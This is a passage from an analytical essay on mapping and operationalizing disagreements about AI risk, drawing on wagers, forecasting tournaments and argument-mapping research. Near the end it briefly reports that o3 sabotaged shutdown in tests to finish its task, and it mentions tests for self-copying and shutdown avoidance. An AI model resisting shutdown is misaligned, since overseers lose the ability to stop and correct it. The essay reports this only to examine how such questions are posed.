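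However, a list doesn't show how the arguments overlap. AI Impacts notes that many of the ten describe the same scenarios or use the same evidence. Suppose a reader thinks each argument describes a 5 per cent risk. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40 per cent. If all ten arguments described the same scenario in different words, the chance would still be 5 per cent. A map with one box per scenario would show which figure was closer to the truth.

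The public map *Arguing about Artificial Intelligence* includes Müller and Cannon's objection that the standard argument equivocates on "intelligence". The map correctly attaches this objection to the inference rather than to a premise, since Müller and Cannon accept each premise in the sense of "intelligence" it uses.

But the map uses one node for both Bostrom's argument and Müller and Cannon's shorter version. The commentary acknowledges that their premises differ, since the shorter version leaves out instrumental convergence, but treats them as "essentially the same". As a result, any objection to the shorter version also counts against Bostrom's argument. That may be fair, but it needs an argument, and the shared node makes it look settled.

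The same project uses software to work out which claims survive the objections to them. One test case is Chalmers's premise that AI somewhat more intelligent than people will lead to AI far more intelligent still. The software first rates the premise undecided, then acceptable when Chalmers's replies to the objections are added, unacceptable after a further objection, and undecided again after one more reply. The result depends on which arguments people have entered, and the software gives a weak objection as much force as a strong one.

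### Evidence from teaching

Most research on argument mapping is about whether it improves students' critical thinking. Researchers usually report an *effect size*, a difference in scores divided by how much scores typically vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

The most favourable summary is *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* (van Gelder, 2015), written by an advocate of the method. It pools 26 studies that tested students before and after a one-semester course. The average gain was about 0.7 overall and 0.85 in the 15 studies with the most intensive practice.

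Students improve somewhat without any such course, so van Gelder compares these gains with other pooled results of about 0.11 for an ordinary university semester and 0.34 for critical-thinking courses in general. Clearinghouse Unterricht (2023) reports a similar average of 0.30 from a later analysis of critical-thinking teaching, covering primary-school pupils through to adults. But these comparisons involve different students taking different tests, and the mapping courses may also have had keener teachers or more homework. Van Gelder says nobody had yet run a large randomized trial.

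Between 2013 and 2017, Cullen and colleagues studied 105 first-year Princeton students who took a 12-week seminar in which they mapped arguments from philosophy papers. The students spent about five and a half hours a week on exercises and received detailed feedback. A comparison group of 56 students took their usual courses. For this group, the researchers mainly sought students who had wanted to join the seminar but couldn't get a place.

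The seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly than before on a reasoning test from the law-school entrance exam, while the others improved by about 0.5, an effect size of 0.71. The seminar students had started with slightly lower scores, and adjusting for this reduced their advantage to about 1.5 questions. In a separate comparison, a marker who didn't know who had taken the seminar graded 15 essays by seminar students and 44 by students from a lecture course. The seminar students did better, with an effect size of 0.87.

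These are impressive results for a single course, but they don't show that the diagrams caused them. Students weren't randomly assigned to the seminar, and nobody in the comparison group got the same amount of practice in analysing arguments without diagrams. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this and describe laboratory experiments they had begun to compare diagrams with matching prose.

There is also reason to be careful with the older results. Many earlier studies used a different test, the California Critical Thinking Skills Test. When students in more recent studies took both tests, their gains on the law-school questions were a third as large as their gains on the California test.

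Newer work has not removed these doubts. Crudele and Raffaghelli's *Promoting Critical Thinking Through Argument Mapping* found that students at an Italian university improved over three tests, but the study had no comparison group, so some of the gain could have come from practice. *Charting the field* (2025), a review of research on visualizing arguments, notes that many studies suggest benefits but that researchers still need to consolidate the evidence.

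These results are about critical thinking, logical reasoning and essay writing in general, not about whether mapping helps people detect equivocation. A student could improve at all three and still miss a word that changes its meaning. A direct test would give people a mix of sound arguments and arguments that equivocate. Some people would draw maps with a separate box for each reading, some would draw ordinary maps, and some would write prose notes for the same length of time. The test would also have to count false alarms, because someone who suspects equivocation everywhere would catch every real case.

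### Maps drawn by language models

Language models can now do much of the work of finding premises. In the September 2026 version of *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong analysed what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI's risks and effects. Two models extracted each guest's conclusions and premises, and a third checked the results against the source and combined them. This produced 1,943 conclusions, 76 per cent of which relied on at least one premise that the speaker never stated.

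The models also labelled each premise as a fact, forecast, causal claim, definition or value. About 40 per cent of the definitions were unstated, compared with 9 per cent of the facts. That makes shifts in meaning hard to notice, because listeners can't check a definition that nobody has stated.

Yet the study also suggests that clearing up every ambiguous word would resolve little of the disagreement about existential risk. It used the models to look for the root disagreements between optimists and pessimists, meaning those that would remain if the others were resolved. Causal claims accounted for 40 per cent of them, forecasts for 26 per cent, facts for 19 per cent and values for 11 per cent, which leaves about 4 per cent for definitions.

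The method might miss ambiguity for two reasons. First, it compares one speaker with another, whereas a shift usually happens within one speaker's argument. Second, when a premise is missing, the models supply one that makes the argument work, on the assumption that the speaker meant to be coherent. This is a sensible way to interpret people, but if the argument seemed to work only because a word changed its meaning, the added premise could hide the problem.

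In one of the extracted conclusions, the models summarize Roman Yampolskiy as concluding that controlling superintelligence is "effectively unsolvable in the long run" and that it is "impossible to guarantee permanent safety". These are different claims, so they need separate boxes under the rules above. Several of the premises, such as that no complex software has stayed free of bugs indefinitely, support the second claim. To reach the first, which is stronger, one could add the premise that a small but constant chance of failure becomes a near certainty over enough time.

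The distinction also affects the comparison with Yann LeCun. In the models' summary, he concludes that the risks are "overstated and manageable". This contradicts the claim that control is unsolvable, but it is compatible with the claim that safety can't be guaranteed, because people manage many risks that they can't eliminate.

*Context and Theoretical Foundations* proposes using language models to turn written arguments into networks of claims, each with a probability. The models would first extract the claims and the connections between them, then assign the probabilities. This could save hundreds of hours, but the chapter's examples show why someone has to check the results.

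The chapter attributes six probabilities to Carlsmith's argument, beginning with 80 per cent for transformative AI "this century". Carlsmith's first premise was about what would happen by 2070, and he gave it 65 per cent. The chapter's six figures multiply to 6.4 per cent, but it gives the product as 5 per cent. In another example, the network gives a 20 per cent probability of human disempowerment and a 95 per cent probability of catastrophe after disempowerment. These imply a catastrophe risk of at least 19 per cent, but the network lists it as 5 per cent.

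A simple program could catch the errors in arithmetic. But only a reader who knows the original would notice that "by 2070" has become "this century", and nobody can check a very large map this way. *Why They Disagree* counts 19,499 points of disagreement about existential risk alone, while its two human coders checked the extracted arguments of thirty speakers. Someone who suspects a shift in one argument needs perhaps half a dozen boxes, which hold each reading of the disputed sentence, the evidence that supports it and the conclusion that depends on it.

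## Turning disputed claims into questions that can be settled

A map can show which premise two people disagree about, but not which of them is right. To find that out, they have to *operationalize* the premise, which means restating it so that a named observation would settle whether it is true. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write out the weak and strong readings, and ask each side which ones it accepts.
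2. Find an observation on which the two sides expect different results.
3. Fix the date, the threshold, the source of the data and the judge.
4. Ask each side to confirm that the question captures its view, and to say beforehand what it would conclude from each answer.

### From a vague sentence to a finished question

The sentence "AI will transform the economy" has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading is that AI will raise output gradually, as electricity did. The strong reading is that output will soon grow several times faster than normal. Someone can easily accept the weak reading and reject the strong one.

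In August 2026, over a few days of posts on X, the economist Benjamin Moll, the philosopher William MacAskill and three others turned something close to the strong reading into a bet. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets the threshold at a 15 per cent rise in US output per person within a year, at some point before the end of 2033. Growth of 3 per cent next year would have been useless as a test, because both sides could expect it.

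The left-hand column below is an invented first draft, and the right-hand column gives the terms they agreed.

| First draft | What could go wrong | Agreed terms |
|---|---|---|
| The US economy | People could cite different measures | Inflation-adjusted output per person, from one named official series |
| grows by 15% in a year | An ordinary recovery from a deep recession might qualify | Output per person is at least 15% above its highest level up to a year earlier |
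| per person | Statisticians might one day count AI systems as people | Only humans count |
| by the end of 2033 | Statisticians revise their figures | The first qualifying release settles the bet, but between 14.5% and 15.5% everyone waits for the third estimate |
| (no judge) | The government might abandon the series | A neutral arbiter decides |

The recession clause keeps a recovery from counting as fast growth. If output per person fell from 100 to 85 and was back at 98 a year later, it would have grown by 15.3 per cent in a year while still being below its old peak. Moll, who bet against fast growth, posted that clause. MacAskill posted the one about humans, since counting AI systems as people would have lowered output per "person". Each closed a loophole that could have cost him money, which is a good reason to let both sides look for loopholes in a draft.

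MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000, so the bet is worthwhile for anyone who puts that side's chance of winning above 20 per cent. Someone who puts it at 30 per cent gains an average of 0.3 × $4 − 0.7 × $1 = $0.50 for each dollar staked. But the bet shows only whether each person's estimate is above or below 20 per cent, so the two estimates could be as close as 19 and 21 per cent.

Even these terms have gaps. The parties will choose the arbiter later, when a dispute may make it harder to agree on one. If MacAskill wins, Moll will send the money "to a charity he chooses", and "he" could refer to either of them.

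The bet is also about growth, so it can't settle whether AI is dangerous. A catastrophe might even count as fast growth. If a disaster killed half the population and cut output by 40 per cent, output per person would rise by 20 per cent, and MacAskill's side would win, assuming the figures were still published.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky's search for a bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble with the second step. In 2021 they spent a long time arguing about takeoff and looking for something to bet on. Yudkowsky was willing to argue about Christiano's output-doubling test but said its phrasing didn't convey his view.

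Yudkowsky then named several developments that seemed likelier in Christiano's picture of the future than in his own. He recalled three of them in a comment on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022):

- Programmers of a certain standard would earn $10 million a year.
- Someone would spend $10 trillion on training a single AI model.
- The world economy would double within four years at some point before the world ended.

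Christiano didn't expect many programmers to earn that much, and he thought humanity would face the danger from misaligned AI before anyone spent $10 trillion on a model. He was happy to bet on economic growth, but it was hard to say when Yudkowsky would have won. He suggested paying once the end of the world looked too close to leave time for four years of rapid growth, but admitted that this was unsatisfying.

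Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for secondary-school students. Christiano gave an 8 per cent chance that an AI built before the contest would win a gold medal at any IMO from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16.

Yudkowsky put the chance of an AI winning a gold medal at 16% and Christiano put it at 8%, so neither thought it likely. Christiano measured how much credit the better forecaster should get by comparing the probabilities that each had assigned to the actual outcome. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would have assigned that outcome twice the probability that Christiano had, which is one bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favour. If no AI did, the ratio would be only 92/84, or about 1.1, which is roughly an eighth of a bit in Christiano's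 favour. Christiano added that neither of them had thought very carefully about the question, so observers could reasonably change their opinions less than this.

He also said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a "hard takeoff" from 30 to perhaps 50 per cent. He thought it would be little evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in getting AI to prove theorems.

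In July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced systems that had each solved five of the six problems. Both scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold (Willison, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). Yudkowsky therefore won the bet. An online market on it resolved to "yes" in December, and a commenter reported that Christiano had confirmed the result.

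The victory settled only part of what the two had been arguing about. *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (Epoch AI, 2025) points out that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. The medal was therefore weak evidence of progress. Christiano had been more confident in predicting that no AI would solve the hardest problem, usually the sixth, and gave only a 4 per cent chance that one would. Neither company's system solved it.

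He had explained in 2022 that this was closer to what he believed. He thought machines would find unusual, one-off problems very hard, but that a machine might win gold without solving any of those if the selection of problems was lucky. By the time the market resolved, one commenter had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

### One medal and several answers

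The wager was also ambiguous for more than three years. Yudkowsky had referred to the technical capability existing "by end of 2025", while Christiano had meant an AI built before the contest, which takes place in July. A system built in October that could solve July's problems would meet Yudkowsky's condition but not Christiano's.

Traders on the prediction site Manifold noticed related problems with the question *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. They argued about whether a new model would count if it solved the 2024 problems in 2025 without having seen them. One trader thought the capability would then exist, at least in the spirit of the bet. Another replied that the AI had to come before the contest, and bet 10,000 units of play money on "no". Christiano eventually said he would judge only by the 2025 contest.

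Christiano also wrote a long list of rules, which appears on another copy of the page for *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. There would be no partial credit, and the AI would have four and a half hours for each day's problems. Its makers couldn't run a hundred complete attempts and report the best, or adjust the system after seeing the problems. Christiano thought Yudkowsky could defensibly claim victory because of an attempt late in 2025, but that this would mean "we just weren't predicting the same event". He would have given a 10 per cent chance instead of 8 if such attempts counted.

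Other people wrote questions about the same contest that sounded almost identical:

| What the question required | Result |
|---|---|
| Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledges that an AI has won gold | Yes |
| The AI was publicly accessible before the 2025 contest | No |
| Either of two named competitions for AI shows that an AI has won by the end of 2025 | Traders priced "yes" at a tenth of a cent on the dollar |

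The second row comes from *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), and the third from *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*. These markets can differ even if everyone reports the facts accurately. The question in the first row is relevant to someone worried about what companies can do in private, and the question in the second row is relevant to someone worried about what the public could misuse. A writer who quoted only "the market says no" could easily mislead readers about what AI had achieved.

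### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

Two people who fail to find a good question may have needed more time and help, which the Forecasting Research Institute gave to 22 people. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier tournament in which four months of discussion barely changed the views of either the specialists or the "superforecasters". Some readers suspected that the two sides hadn't understood each other.

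In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the institute's follow-up brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The concerned participants were specialists recommended by members of the effective altruism community, including staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours, and the median concerned participant for 31. Participants also met in pairs on video calls, where they summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes.

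Everyone used the same definition of existential catastrophe. It meant either human extinction or a collapse that begins before 2100 and keeps the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| Forecast | Median concerned participant | Median sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (first answer) | 25% | 0.1% |
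| The same, at the end of the project | 20% | 0.12% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| By 2100, AI outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields | 88% | 90% |
| AI causes at least one of several very bad outcomes in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

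The discussions contributed little to the small convergence in the first two rows. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to respond to AI after the release of GPT-4.

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on 33 of them. They wanted questions that would resolve by 2030 and were likely to change people's minds about 2100. An alarming event that almost certainly won't happen is a poor crux by this measure, even if it would change everyone's mind.

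One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would shrink the disagreement between the median pair of opponents by only about 5 per cent on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

Part of the reason is that someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent can't consistently expect to see evidence that raises it to 1 per cent more than 10 per cent of the time, because 10 per cent of 1 per cent is already 0.1 per cent. So a confident sceptic will expect nearly every test to change their view very little.

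The concerned group tended to care most about questions on alignment research, while the sceptics cared more about questions on lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects, the subject of Moll and MacAskill's bet, weren't strong cruxes for either group. Whether their own peers would change their minds was a very informative question for both. People may trust their peers to notice important evidence, but this question doesn't identify what that evidence would be.

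### How much of the gap was verbal

Very little of the gap between the two groups' forecasts for 2100 came from using words differently. Both groups answered the same question with the same definition, and they could summarize each other's arguments well. The gap also didn't depend on whether a few people survive in remote places. When the question was about the deaths of 60 per cent of humanity, the concerned group's median was 31 percentage points above the sceptics', compared with 20 points for existential catastrophe. The ratio between the medians was smaller, though, at 32 instead of about 170.

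An AI takeover that most people survive might not count as a catastrophe under the study's definition, though many people worry about that outcome. One concerned participant lowered their estimate because they had come to think a takeover was more likely than a catastrophe as the study defined it. A broader definition would have included that outcome, but we can't tell whether it would have widened or narrowed the gap.

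Much of the real disagreement was about timing. Both groups expected very capable AI by 2100, but the median sceptic thought it would take centuries longer to displace humans. If the question had been "Will AI be terrible for humanity?", with no date, some of the apparent disagreement would have come from people imagining different periods. The groups' agreement about the next 1,000 years can't be checked within their lifetimes, and it is also hard to interpret. That question covered more outcomes, including a halving of the population and very low well-being, so we can't tell whether the longer period or the wider range of outcomes brought the answers together.

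The label "sceptic" made the two groups seem further apart on policy than they were. One sceptic called a 1 per cent risk high. Another saw no reason for governments to respond differently if the chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying was 25 per cent rather than 1 per cent.

The researchers chose these 22 people because they disagreed, so the results don't show how much of the wider debate is verbal. The results do fit the finding in *Why They Disagree* that definitions account for few of the root disagreements about existential risk. People in other fields also often fail to convert the other side. In a survey described in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of scholars who had worked with their opponents reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24 per cent reported no change and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

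*The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* says the institute lists cruxes better than similar projects do, but asks where the model of the world behind such forecasts is. Two people's probabilities can show that they disagree without showing why, which is one reason to keep the argument map after writing the question.

### What changed once "strong AGI" had a definition

Fixing the meaning of a term sometimes reveals a lot of agreement. In July 2025 Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of "AI as Normal Technology", and Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, attended a workshop with the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. They spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

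The result was a joint statement in the magazine Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). It defines "strong AGI" as something like "humans in the cloud". Such systems could learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and do almost everything people do, faster and more cheaply.

With this definition, both sides accept that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI and that it would not be one if strong AGI arrived within the next decade. The *AI 2027* authors add that it might stop being normal somewhat earlier. The dispute over whether AI is a normal technology was therefore partly verbal, because the two sides were thinking about different systems. Their substantive disagreement is about whether strong AGI will come soon. In November 2025, the *AI 2027* authors' median dates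 for it were 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to outperform the best AIs in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

Both sides also agreed on several policies:

- Developers should be open about their safety measures, and independent auditors should check their systems.
- Governments should build up enough expertise to follow what AI companies are doing.
- Nobody should give current AIs autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons.
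- Nobody should rely on alignment as the last line of defence, because it remains unsolved.

They agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, too, although Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that there will be one.

Some of the agreement about AI's future is weaker than it looks. Kapoor and colleagues say it is "possible" that by 2027 or 2028 AI will match or beat experts on every benchmark in certain technical reports. They also say none of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris by the end of 2029. Someone who gave either event a 30 per cent chance and someone who gave it 80 per cent could both sign these statements. They would need to write down their probabilities to find out whether they agree.

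Another shared expectation was that in early 2029 AIs would still be unable to "independently discover new science". A year later, a mathematician working with Claude found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis described earlier, which the Lean community certified as correct. Whether that counts against the expectation depends on whether mathematics is a science and how much human guidance "independently" allows. A judge would need answers to both questions before 2029.

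Even the definition of strong AGI leaves something in dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor think the term describes a system together with its environment, and that nobody could build strong AGI in a laboratory without feedback from the real world. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will automate research inside AI companies first. If a company announced in 2028 that it had strong AGI but hadn't released it, the two sides might disagree about whether this was possible.

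### When the answer misses the dispute

A threshold can mislead even when everyone has agreed to it. In the growth bet, the side that expected fast growth would lose if output per person rose by 14 per cent a year for seven years, reaching 2.5 times its starting level, but would win if it rose by 16 per cent in one year and then stagnated. This is tolerable in a bet, which needs a winner. People who want to know whose view of the economy was better should also record how likely each side thought growth of 5, 10 and 20 per cent was.

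The answer options can cause a similar problem. The institute's later expert panel gave experts three scenarios for AI in 2030 but no "none of these" option. An expert who expected less progress than even the slowest scenario described would still have had to choose that scenario.

A proxy can fail to track what people care about. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* defines a crash by the end of 2026 as at least two of three things: OpenAI's annual revenue falling below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's falling below $400 million, and Nvidia's quarterly revenue from data centres falling below $8.5 billion. The two people who made the bet say such criteria are hard to write. Revenue is easy to check, but "crash" usually refers to share prices, which could fall by 80 per cent while all three revenues stayed above these thresholds.

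Questions about danger can have a similar problem. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of asking whether an AI will resist being shut down. People who think AI is dangerous may picture an AI defying a powerful government, while people who don't may expect a "yes" based on an innocuous case that is "only technically true". In the tests described earlier, o3 often sabotaged a shutdown, apparently mostly to finish its task. A simple yes-or-no question would have resolved to "yes", and both sides could have kept their opinions. For a "yes", a better question would require that the AI had clear instructions to allow the shutdown, could do real damage, and still resisted when the wording was changed.

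Some claims can be tested only after the harm has occurred. Nobody can confirm that the world's population has stayed below one million for a million years, or collect a bet on extinction. Paying the pessimist in advance partly solves the problem with betting. Suppose a sceptic gives a pessimist $100 now, and the pessimist promises to repay $200 in ten years if humanity is still around. Ignoring interest and inflation, the pessimist gains on average if the probability of extinction by then is above 50 per cent. But this doesn't help people who want to know the answer in time to act. They have to rely on earlier signs, and the institute's study suggests that each side will find different signs convincing.

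Narayanan and Kapoor object more generally to forecasting concrete scenarios. In their guide in *AI as Normal Technology*, they write that the *AI 2027* team often asks them what the world will look like in 2027, and they answer that it will look much like 2025. When pressed about 2035 or 2045, they decline to give a concrete scenario because they think the future depends too much on what people and institutions choose to do. They consider such forecasting "only a meaningful activity within" the *AI 2027* team's worldview. They also think people can't resolve predictions about AI without measuring the present much better, and that we might not know whether someone had built AGI even after it happened.

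This is a fair reason to refuse to write a detailed story about 2045, but a weaker reason to refuse to answer narrower questions. Elections also depend on people's choices, yet forecasters give useful probabilities for them. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves answer a narrow question of this kind in their prediction about AI forecasters, described earlier.

Their point about measurement is stronger. The two sides disagree about how quickly people are adopting AI now, so they may struggle to agree on whether a prediction about adoption has come true. The choice of measure also matters. Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their view, because it is about how slowly society absorbs technology. A question about adoption therefore tests their view better than one about benchmarks. But the AI Futures Project sees the main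 disagreement as "paradigmatic". They expect AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, after which today's obstacles will hardly matter, so slow adoption before then wouldn't trouble them.

Both sides still treat recursive self-improvement as evidence, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if it is achieved. To make this a question that can be settled, the two sides would have to say which kind of self-improvement they mean. If AI only sped up researchers, Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably keep their view. Their view would be much harder to defend if AI did all the research at a company, each generation of AI sped up that research more than the last, and the company's products spread through the economy within a couple of years.
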